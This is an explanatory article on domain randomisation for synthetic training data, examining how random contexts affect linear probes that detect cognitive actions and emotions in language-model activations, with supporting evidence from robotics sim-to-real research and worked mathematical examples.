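# Domain randomisation in synthetic training data for classifiers of cognitive behaviour

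## How classifiers of cognitive actions are trained on generated text

Domain randomisation is a method of preparing training data for a machine-learning system by randomly varying the properties of each example that should not matter, so that they carry no information about the right answer. The term comes from robotics, but researchers now also apply the method to text, including to train small classifiers that detect cognitive actions. A cognitive action is a named mental operation, such as analysing a problem, reconsidering a decision or perceiving someone's emotion. The classifier reads the internal state of a language model as the model processes a passage, and outputs a score for how likely the passage is to show the operation. Few experiments have tested these classifiers directly, so much of the evidence on the method comes from similar classifiers for truth, deception, high-stakes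 situations and instruction-following.

Without randomisation, a classifier can learn to detect the setting of a passage instead of the cognitive action in it. For example, a researcher who wants a classifier for *analysing* might gather 700 passages in which somebody analyses something, all set at a university, such as a student picking apart an essay question or a lecturer breaking a proof into steps. For contrast, the researcher adds thousands of passages that show other cognitive actions, spread evenly over twenty everyday settings, including the university. A classifier can then get all of the analysing passages and 95% of the others right by giving high scores only to passages with lectures or exams in them.

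Such classifiers are usually graded by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example, here an analysing passage, above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank negatives above positives. The university detector reaches 0.975 because in 95% of pairs the negative passage has another setting and the detector ranks the pair correctly, while in the other 5% it ties. On new passages, in which people analyse things in kitchens and on holiday as often as they do at university, universities are equally common among positives and negatives, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. A link that holds in the training data but fails where people use the classifier is called a spurious correlation. Test passages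 from the original collection would not have revealed this one, since they contain the same link.

### Activations, probes and generated examples

Classifiers of cognitive actions work on a language model's activations rather than on the words themselves. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long, and these vectors are the activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations without changing the language model.

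Most probes are linear. For an activation *h*, a linear probe computes the score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *b* is a constant and *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the positive examples get high probabilities and the negative ones get low probabilities. *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

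*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained a linear classifier on the activations to predict whether each statement was true. With some pre-processing, the classifier at layer 12 labelled 94% of the test statements correctly. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. In later layers, the information either disappears or can no longer be separated by a linear rule.

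A linear probe can compute very little by itself, so anything it detects must already be easy to read from the activations. This is a real but limited safeguard, because the activations for a passage carry information about its topic and vocabulary as well as about what the narrator is doing. Training can therefore produce a probe that detects universities instead of analysing, if that also separates the two groups of examples. The examples have to be written so that topic and vocabulary do not separate the groups.

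Ordinary text does not come with labels for mental operations, and labelling thousands of passages by hand is slow. Researchers therefore prompt a language model, the generator, to write passages that show a given operation, and they use the request as the label. A passage written in response to a request for *reconsidering* counts as a positive example of reconsidering. The labels are only as accurate as the generator's ability to follow the request, and any patterns it tends to repeat enter the data. A model that gets many requests for an example of analysing, with no further guidance, may well write about students and reports again and again. Random contexts are meant to prevent this repetition.

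### The cognitive-action data set

*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025), a short paper from Johns Hopkins University, introduced the data set that applies this idea to cognitive actions. Chulo and Joshi compiled 45 cognitive actions from six frameworks in psychology and education, including Bloom's taxonomy of educational objectives, Guilford's model of the intellect, Gross's model of emotion regulation and the Mayer–Salovey model of emotional intelligence. Each action has a name and a definition of a few words.

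| Category | Number of actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | 7 | reconsidering a belief or decision; suspending judgment |
| Analytical | 16 | analysing (breaking down into components); questioning an assumption |
| Creative | 6 | counterfactual reasoning ("what if" thinking); reframing a situation |
| Emotional | 15 | emotion perception (identifying emotions in oneself or others); accepting |
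| Memory | 1 | remembering |

Merging six frameworks produced some near-duplicate actions. The definition of *noticing* includes noticing a pattern, but *pattern recognition* is a separate entry. *Emotion receiving* means becoming aware of emotions, which is hard to tell apart from *emotion perception*. The overlap matters because a passage written for one action later serves as a negative example for all the others, including its near-duplicates.

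Chulo and Joshi used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to generate 700 passages for each action, 31,500 in all. They used the same template each time to request an example of someone performing the action. It included the action's name and definition and a setting, which they call a domain, picked at random from a list of twenty. The domains were work, school, daily life, cooking, shopping, exercise, reading, writing, planning, learning, organising, problem-solving, hobbies, personal goals, time management, finances, health, relationships, home projects and travel. The template ended with instructions to write in the first person, keep the example simple and realistic, use two to four sentences at most, focus on the action, use everyday language, and return the example without any explanation. A request for *reconsidering* in the cooking domain might produce a passage whose narrator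 starts following a recipe and then has second thoughts.

If every context was equally likely to be drawn, each action has an average of 35 passages in each context. The counts vary because the procedure drew contexts at random, but about 90% of action-context pairs should have between 25 and 45 passages. School scenes then make up about 5% of the analysing passages and about 5% of the rest. If Gemma kept to the setting it was given, a classifier that detected only school scenes would have an AUROC within about 0.01 of 0.5 when separating analysing passages from the rest, compared with 0.975 in the university example.

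Two details of the template limit what varying the context can achieve. Several of the contexts, such as problem-solving, planning and learning, are names of mental activities, so they are harder to separate from the action than cooking or travel. The template also supplies the action's name without forbidding its use, so a passage for *reconsidering* may contain the word "reconsider" whatever the context.

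Chulo and Joshi give a reason for each main design choice. They say first-person narration captures the "internal phenomenology of cognitive processes" and so gives a probe a more direct signal than third-person description. Short passages stay with a single action. Random contexts keep the model from learning "spurious correlations between cognitive actions and specific contexts", and their example is the one above, *analysing* tied exclusively to academic scenes. This reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it. They do not report building a second data set with fixed or unbalanced contexts, training probes on it for comparison, or evaluating probes on contexts held out of training. It is therefore unknown how much, if at all, the randomisation improved these probes.

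### From passages to probes

Chulo and Joshi then used Gemma-3-4B again, this time as the model under study. They fed each passage back into it with a fixed suffix, "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is", and recorded the activation at the last token at each layer from 0 to 30. This type of language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the last token can draw on everything before it. They added the suffix to read every passage at a consistent final position, and added it again whenever they applied the finished probes. The suffix also prompts the model to name the action as its next word, which makes it harder to tell what the probes detect.

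They trained 45 linear probes on these activations, each to separate one action from the rest. The probe for *analysing* has the 700 analysing passages as its positives and draws its negatives from the 30,800 passages for the other 44 actions. If all of these are used, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 97.8% of the time, which is one reason to report AUROC instead of accuracy. They trained the probes with AdamW, a standard optimisation algorithm, using a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and stopped training early based on AUROC. They report scores layer by layer, so each action presumably has a separate probe at every layer.

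Like the random contexts, the choice of negatives helps to keep a probe from relying on irrelevant features. Positives and negatives are all short first-person passages in everyday language from the same generator, so none of these shared features can help a probe tell them apart. But a negative may also show the target action. A passage written for *noticing* in which the narrator spots a recurring pattern is a negative for *pattern recognition*, though a human judge might well accept it as a positive. The training data also contain nothing like a weather report or a bus timetable, since all 31,500 passages come from requests for some cognitive action. A probe trained on them learns to rank one cognitive action above others, but this training does not establish how it scores text that contains none.

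### The reported scores

The published scores are inconsistent. In the body of the paper, Chulo and Joshi report an average AUROC of 0.78 and an average F1 of 0.68 across the 45 actions. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. Unlike AUROC, it depends heavily on how many negatives the test contains, which the paper does not report.) The figure captions give higher scores. In them, the average over actions peaks at 0.948 at layer 9, and performance stays strong from layer 5 to layer 24. The captions also give averages across all layers for single actions, from 0.988 for *suspending judgment* and 0.984 for *counterfactual reasoning* down to 0.837 for *understanding* and 0.778 for *emotion responding*.

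These numbers cannot all describe the same evaluation. If 0.778 is the lowest average for any action, the mean over all 45 must be at least 0.789, which is what it would be if every action without a published average had scored 0.778. The strong results across the middle layers suggest the true mean is well above that. The 0.78 may come from a different split of the data or an earlier run, but the paper does not address the gap.

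Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) reprinted the paper in March 2026 in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop in Singapore, without changing the scores in the text or the captions. The reprint adds a link to the paper's code, so other researchers could in principle check whether the text or the captions are right.

Whichever is right, it describes performance on passages that Gemma-3-4B wrote. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) also trained probes on generated text, for four concepts. One model wrote all of the examples in matched pairs from one prompt, with a new sentence template for each pair and diverse contexts added to encourage variation. The paper still warns that training and test examples may follow the same distribution, and that test accuracy "may be slightly misleading" as a guide to performance on unseen data. The warning applies at least as strongly to the cognitive-action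 probes, whose passages all follow a single template.

### What the probes were for

Chulo and Joshi built the probes to study theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. They used BigToM, a collection of short stories about belief. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy elsewhere, and the model must say which milk she believes the pitcher contains. They steered Gemma-3-4B by adding a fixed vector to its activations, derived from the difference between correct and incorrect answers to 752 such stories. On 1,000 stories in which the character's belief is false, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. For each cognitive action, they then counted how many of the layers from 10 to 20 had a probe signal that the action was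 present. The results section reports that steering raised the count for *emotion perception* by 1.73 layers on average and lowered the count for *questioning* by 1.24, but the abstract gives 2.23 and 0.78. Chulo and Joshi conclude that the improvement comes from emotional understanding rather than analytical reasoning. This interpretation depends on the probes detecting what their names suggest.

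### Other probes trained on generated stories

The most similar probes deal with emotions, and their training data controls context more strictly. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. It paired every emotion with the same 100 topics and used 12 stories for each pairing, or 205,200 in total. The topics are small events, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The eviction notice therefore appears with *calm* exactly as often as with *desperate*. Pairing every emotion with every topic guarantees this balance, which drawing topics at random achieves only on average, but it requires many more stories.

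Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to control cues other than the topic. They told the generator not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, and asked for a mix of first-person and third-person narration. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. They had noticed that features unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the readings, so they ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which the activations varied, and removed these from the emotion directions. Even so, they write that the results are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". A confound is a property other than the target that correlates with the label in the training data, such as the university in the opening example.

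*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, uses the same crossed design on a smaller scale, with five stories for each pairing of 23 emotions and 25 topics. The stories again don't name the emotion. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied the activations. Chulo and Joshi, like Sofroniew and colleagues, used one model for both tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether a direction reflects the concept or the way that model writes about it.

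In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of generator matters. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then derived emotion directions in both models from both sets. They compared the layout of those directions with human ratings of the emotion words. For pleasantness, the two matched well whichever model had written the stories, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. For arousal, the difference between excited and sleepy, the match depended on the generator. The correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in one and 0.41 in the other with Gemma's. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity but have not checked. The result is only suggestive, since the study used two generators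 and nine stories per emotion, but it appears in both models, which is evidence against a simple match between a model and its own prose. Choosing topics at random does not remove this kind of generator effect.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that a classifier can distinguish emotions in generated stories without using language-model activations. The stories came from an independent replication of the Anthropic study, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions across 100 topics. Almost all of the texts that the replication discarded had named the emotion. The remaining 709 stories include between 41 and 91 per emotion, so not every emotion has a story on every topic. Barenholtz kept the same quarter of the topics out of training for every emotion. He represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, ignoring word order. These vectors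 give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. On the unseen topics, the classifier separated each emotion from the other eleven with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors.

The stories never name the emotion and the test topics are new, yet most of the signal comes from vocabulary alone. Balancing the topics stops a classifier from relying on topic, but it does not remove the words that go with grief or anger in any setting. Barenholtz's figures come from emotions and longer stories, so they do not transfer directly to the 45 cognitive actions. But Chulo and Joshi report no such text-only baseline, and their prompt, unlike the one for the emotion stories, allowed the generator to name the cognitive action in the passage.

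## Where domain randomisation comes from: evidence from robotics

Roboticists developed domain randomisation so that they could train robots on simulated images and then use the robots in the real world. A vision system needs thousands of labelled images, and for a robot arm each label may be the exact position of an object on a table. Measuring those positions by hand is slow, whereas a simulator already stores the coordinates of everything in the scene, so it can label every image correctly with almost no extra work. But simulated images differ from photographs. Their surfaces may be too smooth or their shadows too sharp, and a neural network can learn to rely on such features to locate the object. It then fails on images from a real camera, even though it works in the simulator.

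The reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the real world, affects movement as well as vision. In their review *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note that a policy (the rule by which a robot chooses its actions) can do very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Domain randomisation instead varies the simulator's settings so widely that a network cannot rely on any one of them.

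### Locating objects with unrealistic images

Sadeghi and Levine had already trained a quadcopter controller in simulated scenes that used about 200 mostly realistic materials. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave up realism altogether and attempted a task that needs more precision. They trained a network to take a single webcam image of a table and output the coordinates of a particular object on it.

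For each training image, they drew the following at random:

- the colours and patterns of the table, floor, robot and every object
- the positions of the objects, including up to ten irrelevant ones, which they call distractors
- the number, position and shininess of the lights
- the camera's position within a small box, its angle and its field of view
- the amount of noise in the image

The patterns were plain colours, gradients and checks. The target object also changed colour from image to image, so only its size and shape stayed the same. Tobin and colleagues hypothesised that, with enough variety in the simulator, a network would treat the real world as just another variation.

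They tested the idea on 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes. Some images showed the object alone, some showed it with distractors, and some showed it partly hidden as well as surrounded by distractors. The average error was about 1.5 cm, with the camera 70 to 105 cm away. On simulated images it was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomisation had narrowed the reality gap without closing it. The detectors were still accurate enough for a robot arm guided by two of them to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many in cluttered scenes.

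Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably if the images shared fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures. Training on 10,000 images with 1,000 combinations worked about as well as training on only 1,000 images, so additional images helped little when they repeated textures. Keeping the camera fixed during training raised the error on isolated objects from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, while leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

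Leaving distractor objects out of the training images had the largest effect. A network trained without them still located an isolated object to within 1.5 cm, but its error rose to 7.2 cm when other objects were on the table, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Both networks had trained with random textures, lights and camera positions, but that variety did not prepare the first network for distractors, which were missing from its training data.

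### Comparison with realistic images and real data

Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied the method to detecting cars in street photographs. They placed 3D models of cars at random positions, covered them with random photographs, added floating shapes as distractors and put another random photograph behind them. They compared these images, as training data, with Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset designed to resemble KITTI as closely as possible. KITTI is the set of real street scenes they used for testing. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is out of 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the cars or a smaller share of its detections are mistakes.

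The realistic images did slightly better with one type of detector (79.7 to 78.1). The randomised images did better with the other two (71.5 to 64.6 and 46.3 to 36.1). This is a surprisingly good result for images that Tremblay and colleagues describe as "almost cartoonish", but the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation, because they used 100,000 randomised images and only 2,500 realistic ones. They also stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off and reported the best results, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

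A second set of experiments is better evidence on randomisation itself, because it changed one component at a time. The score was 73.7 with everything randomised, but fell to 67.6 with fixed lighting and to 69.0 without random textures on the cars.

When the detectors were set to find nearly all of the cars, those trained on randomised images made more false detections than those trained on Virtual KITTI. Tremblay and colleagues suspect this is because they placed cars at random, whereas real cars are often parked in rows. A car's surroundings help predict where other cars will be, and random placement removes this useful evidence along with the misleading evidence. Similarly, if people analyse things more often at work than on holiday, a probe trained on random contexts cannot use that fact. This loss is intended when the probe is supposed to detect the cognitive action itself.

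Real data made a much larger difference than the choice between the two synthetic sets. The detector that started with randomised images scored 98.5 after training on 6,000 real images, compared with about 97 for one that started with Virtual KITTI and about 96 for one trained only on the real images. Randomised images were therefore useful alongside real ones, but a detector trained on them alone scored only 78.1. Chulo and Joshi's cognitive-action probes had no equivalent of the real images, because Gemma wrote all their training passages.

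### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when a policy trained this way is certain to work in reality. They treat the simulator as a collection of *M* worlds that differ in hidden physical properties, such as friction. They assume that one of these worlds matches the real one exactly, though nobody knows which. They also assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all *M* worlds, that the policy can remember what has happened so far, and that a robot acting suitably can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average.

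The gap is the reward that this policy loses in the real world over *H* steps, compared with the best possible policy for that world. At worst it could lose everything, which is a gap of *H*. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some constant *c*,

gap ≤ *c* · *D* · √(*M*³ *H* log(*MH*)).

If we ignore the logarithm, a task four times as long has a bound only twice as large, so the bound on the loss per step halves. This is because a robot with memory can work out from its first few attempts how slippery a surface is and adjust.

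The proof starts by supposing that some strategy loses at most *C* in every one of the *M* worlds, for example by first testing which world it is in. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its total loss over all the worlds cannot exceed that strategy's total, which is at most *MC*. Its loss in any world cannot be negative, so its loss in the real one is also at most *MC*. The rest of the proof constructs a strategy for which *C* grows roughly with the square root of *H*.

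The bound gets weaker as the number of worlds increases. Doubling *M* makes it nearly three times as large. Chen and colleagues also show that for some collections of worlds, every policy has a gap of at least the order of √(*DMH*), so a gap that grows with *M* is sometimes unavoidable. When there are infinitely many worlds, as when friction can take any value in a range, they also assume that training has some chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and that the policy earns similar rewards in worlds that are close together. Without these assumptions, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*, so randomisation may guarantee nothing useful.

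A robot with memory can identify the friction over a series of attempts and respond to it. A probe judges one passage and an object detector sees one image, so neither can learn from a series of attempts, and this part of the theory does not apply directly to them. The detector has to give the same answer whatever the texture, and the probe whatever the context. The theory's more general requirement, that training should include conditions close to those in which people will use the system, still applies.

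### Where the technique now stands in robotics

Domain randomisation remains common, but it is now one of several methods. Aljalbout and colleagues list it alongside building simulations from real measurements, simplifying what the robot senses, and training on simulated and real data together.

Measuring a system's properties, when possible, can work much better than randomising them. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained a controller for a pendulum whose mass and length were unknown. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. The controller scored −771 when trained on a wrong guess about the mass and length, and −749 when trained on values randomised over a wide range that included the true ones, which is not a significant improvement. It scored −344 when trained on estimates from ten trial runs. Rizvi and Tomar conclude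 that a policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They do not report giving the controller a memory, which Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires. Their "real" pendulum was a second simulation with the same physics, and they expect randomisation to be more valuable when the simulator's equations are wrong.

Domain randomisation has clear benefits for physical robots, but they depend on what researchers vary. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They used 100 simulated demonstrations per task to train a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They randomised five properties, first separately and then together. The table gives the average success rate over their five tasks.

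| Property varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Jin and colleagues found that varying table height and camera position, which change where things appear, helped more than varying background and lighting. Distractors hardly helped, although they had been essential for Tobin and colleagues. The two results are not directly comparable, because Tobin and colleagues tested on images that contained distractors, while Jin and colleagues averaged over many kinds of change. But the contrast suggests that no ranking of properties holds for every task, so choosing what to vary is a substantial part of the method. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even versions that adjust the ranges automatically are limited to the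 parameters somebody selected.

More recently, Jin and colleagues found that more realistic rendering improved success on real robots, up to a moderate level of detail. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to open doors and compared several kinds of visual variation, with 120 trials of each on doors not used in training. Success rates were 5–20% without variation, 66–70% with random plain colours and lighting, and 81–86% with random realistic materials and lighting. Xue, He and colleagues do not specify whether these doors were real or simulated. Plain colours, similar to those of 2017, accounted for most of the improvement, but variation within a realistic range worked better still.

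### From rendered images to generated text

Researchers have also started to apply the method to language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) adds noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools to the training records of language models that operate software tools, where robotics would use noisy sensors and cluttered tables. Generating passages in random contexts departs further from the original method, because of how a simulator produces an image.

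A simulator stores an object's shape, position and texture separately. A researcher can change the texture and redraw the scene without moving the object, so its coordinates are still the correct label. A language model has no such separation. If a researcher asks for an example of *reconsidering* in cooking and then one in finances, the model may write about a cook who decides against more salt, and then about someone who lies awake and decides not to sign a loan. The stakes, the mood and most of the words change along with the context. Some of these differences may also depend on the action. For example, text about reconsidering finances may describe worry, while text about analysing them may describe someone calmly reading a spreadsheet. A probe could then use worry to distinguish the two actions in that context, even though finances appear equally often with both.

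Unlike changing an object's colour, changing the context can also make the label wrong. A model asked to write about *suspending judgment* may do so easily when the context is a piece of health news, but produce some other mental operation when the context is exercise. Mislabelled passages would then be more common in some contexts than in others.

Robotics offers some evidence that it helps to vary the appearance of training data while keeping the content fixed. Jin and colleagues found that changing the background at every step of a movement, instead of once per demonstration, raised average success on the real robot from 15.4% to 21.0%. Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRender*, replaced the conventional renderer with a video generator. Because the generator could have altered the whole scene, they gave it the simulator's depth maps, which record how far away each surface is. It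 then supplied realistic materials and backgrounds while the objects and the robot's movements stayed the same. Robots trained on these videos succeeded in 71% of real trials, about 3.6 times the rate for robots trained with random textures and lighting. Making several videos of each simulated movement, with different descriptions of the scene, raised success by up to 65 percentage points on tasks such as opening a drawer.

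The generator wrote a new passage for every request, so Chulo and Joshi's passages are not matched in this way. The closest equivalent would be to have a model move one passage about reconsidering from a kitchen to a bank without changing the reasoning. But text has no equivalent of a depth map to keep the mental operation fixed, so somebody would have to check that the narrator still reconsiders something in the rewritten passage.

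## Why random contexts should remove a misleading cue, and which cues remain

The argument for random contexts is statistical, so it applies to generated text as well as rendered images. We can also use it to identify which misleading cues remain after randomisation.

### The independence condition

Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, describe the method in terms of probability. They divide the properties that determine an image into relevant ones, *x*, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, *e*, such as its texture. A renderer combines the two into an image, and a network predicts a label *y* from it. Training minimises the network's average error over random draws of *x* and *e*. If *y* is independent of *e*, so that knowing the texture would not help predict the label, training favours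 a network that ignores *e*. For a probe, *e* is the context of a passage and *y* is whether the passage shows the cognitive action.

The proof starts with a predictor that uses the context and has its lowest error on, say, passages about cooking. A second predictor treats every passage as if it were about cooking. Contexts carry no information about the label, and *x* varies in the same way in all of them, so the second predictor has the same error in every context as the first had on cooking. That error is at most the first predictor's average error, so ignoring the context does not increase the average error.

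The proof shows that ignoring *e* is at least as good as using it, but not that training necessarily produces a network that ignores *e*. It also assumes that the network has separate features for *x* and *e*, which Rabinovitz and colleagues admit is idealistic.

Random variation is useful only if it is unrelated to the label. Rabinovitz and colleagues also describe a case in which randomisation fails because the label depends on *e*. A network can learn from unlabelled video by matching each frame to a later frame of the same video. If each video has its own random textures, the two frames share them, and the network can find the match by texture alone. Rabinovitz and colleagues fixed this by rendering the later frame again with new textures.

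### The effect on a simple probe

The simplest linear probe to analyse is the mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used to separate true statements from false ones. Its direction is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Suppose that the activation for a passage set in context *c* is

*h* = *m* + *y* · *a* + *b*(*c*) + noise.

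Here *m* is a baseline shared by all passages, and *y* is 1 if the passage shows analysing and 0 otherwise. The vector *a* is the shift that goes with analysing, and *b*(*c*) is the shift that goes with the context. The noise averages to zero in both groups.

When we subtract the averages, *m* cancels. Each context contributes to both averages in proportion to how often it occurs in them, so the direction of the probe is

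*w* = *a* + Σ *d*(*c*) · *b*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all contexts and *d*(*c*) is the share of positives set in context *c* minus the share of negatives set there. If the contexts are independent of the label, every *d*(*c*) is zero and only *a* remains. The contexts don't have to be equally common, as long as each is as common among positives as among negatives.

The negatives in Chulo and Joshi's data show other actions, so *a* is the shift for analysing minus the average shift for those actions. Anything all the actions share is part of *m* and cancels.

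### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only two axes. Analysing shifts them by 1 along the first axis, and an academic setting shifts them by 3 along the second. All other passages are set in kitchens, which cause no shift. If 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are academic, the direction is

*w* = (1, 0) + (0.9 − 0.1) · (0, 3) = (1, 2.4).

An academic passage without analysis then scores 3 × 2.4 = 7.2, while a passage about someone analysing a recipe in a kitchen scores 1. With random contexts, the direction is (1, 0), so the academic passage scores 0 and the kitchen passage still scores 1.

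More data with the same link between the cue and the label would not stop a classifier from relying on the cue. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes a similar toy model, in which a linear classifier fitted to unlimited data still relies on the misleading features.

We can see how this affects AUROC by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each axis. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an overall AUROC is a weighted average over pairs of groups. In this example, the weight for comparing kitchen positives with academic negatives is the share of positives set in kitchens times the share of negatives that are academic. The probe trained on linked contexts has an AUROC of 0.61 when both passages come from the same context, 0.99 for academic positives against kitchen negatives, and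 only 0.05 for kitchen positives against academic negatives. The table gives the resulting weighted averages for three sets of test passages.

| Academic passages in the test set | AUROC after training on linked contexts | AUROC after training on random contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of positives, 10% of negatives | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 50% of both | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 10% of positives, 90% of negatives | 0.16 | 0.76 |

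Randomisation appears to make the probe worse on test passages with the same link between setting and label as the training data, because the setting predicts the label there. A researcher who tested only on such passages would choose the wrong probe. The probe trained on random contexts is also better when every passage has the same setting (0.76 against 0.61), because the other probe adds noise from the second axis to its scores.

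### Probes trained by optimisation

Chulo and Joshi trained their probes with an optimiser instead of taking mean differences. A theorem from *LEACE* (2023), a method for removing a concept from activations, extends part of the argument to such probes. No linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class. This holds for all convex measures of error, including the one used in logistic regression. The "if" half follows from convexity, because replacing every activation with the average for its class cannot raise the error of a linear classifier. If those averages are equal, the classifier then gives the same output for every example, which is a constant guess.

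With random contexts, *b*(*c*) has the same distribution among positives and negatives, so neither a linear probe nor a more complex classifier could beat a constant guess from this part of the activation alone.

However, even after randomisation has removed the context from a probe's direction, the context can still affect its scores, because the probe receives the whole activation. Suppose an academic setting shifts activations by (1.5, 3) instead of (0, 3), so that it partly resembles analysing. Random contexts still produce the direction (1, 0), but an academic passage without analysis now scores 1.5, more than the 1 for analysing in a kitchen.

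Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, studied this problem for classifiers in general. They found that randomisation makes the best predictor ignore an irrelevant property if each feature depends on the label or on that property, but not on both. The first axis in the last example depends on both. Puli and colleagues show that a predictor trained on randomised data can then do worse than one that ignores its input, if the property and the label are linked in the data the predictor is used on. They therefore randomise the data and also restrict the predictor to combinations of features that leave the irrelevant property with no further information to add about the label.

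Logistic regression partly corrects for the overlap. Marks and Tegmark point out that it tilts a probe away from other features that vary in the data, even if they are unrelated to the label. They consider this a drawback because they want to find the direction that represents truth, but it can help a classifier. They also describe an adjustment to the mean-difference probe that, under some assumptions, gives the same direction as logistic regression. If half of the passages in the last example are academic, the adjusted direction is about (0.85, −0.30), and the kitchen passage correctly scores higher than the academic one, at 0.85 against 0.39.

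The adjustment does not replace randomisation. In the original example with linked contexts, it only changes the direction from (1, 2.4) to about (1, 1.33), so academic text without analysis still scores 4 against 1. It also corrects only for contexts in the training data, and a new context may overlap with the action in some other way.

### Cues that nobody varied

Random contexts do not remove a cue that accompanies the action in every context. For example, the generator might put "let me break this down" in every analysing passage and in no others. Suppose this phrase shifts activations by 2 along a third axis. With random contexts, the direction is (1, 0, 2). A passage with the phrase but no analysis scores 4, while analysis without the phrase scores 1. Using 2,000 contexts instead of 20 would not change this, because the phrase predicts the label equally well in all of them.

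A less consistent cue can still outscore real analysis. If the phrase is 30 percentage points more common among positives than among negatives, its weight in the direction is 0.6, and the phrase alone scores 1.2. The break-even gap is 25 points, and it is lower for cues that shift activations more. For the academic setting, which shifts them by 3, it is 11 points.

In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion for robots. They treat each randomised property as an intervention, a variable that the experimenter sets deliberately, and show in a simple linear model that intervening on every variable is enough to identify those that directly affect a robot's reward. The new values need not be realistic, but the properties that differ in the real world must vary. By the same reasoning, training passages could use odd contexts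 such as a submarine or a circus, but could not keep repeating a fixed phrase.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) study networks that learn without labels by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image. They define an image's content as everything the alterations never change, and prove that such training can recover it under certain conditions. A background that is never altered therefore counts as content, even if the researcher considers it unimportant. Similarly, a probe trained on random contexts treats everything that consistently accompanies the label as part of the action.

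Properties that are the same in every passage cause a different problem. Chulo and Joshi asked for first-person narration throughout, so their data contain no evidence on how third-person narration would affect the scores. If third-person narration shifts activations along the probe's direction, third-person passages will score too high or too low, whether or not anyone in them is analysing anything.

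### Actions that look different in different contexts

Analysing a quarrel may shift activations differently from analysing a spreadsheet, although we have so far assumed the same shift *a* in every context. If the shift in context *c* is *a*(*c*), a mean-difference probe trained on random contexts learns the average of these shifts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

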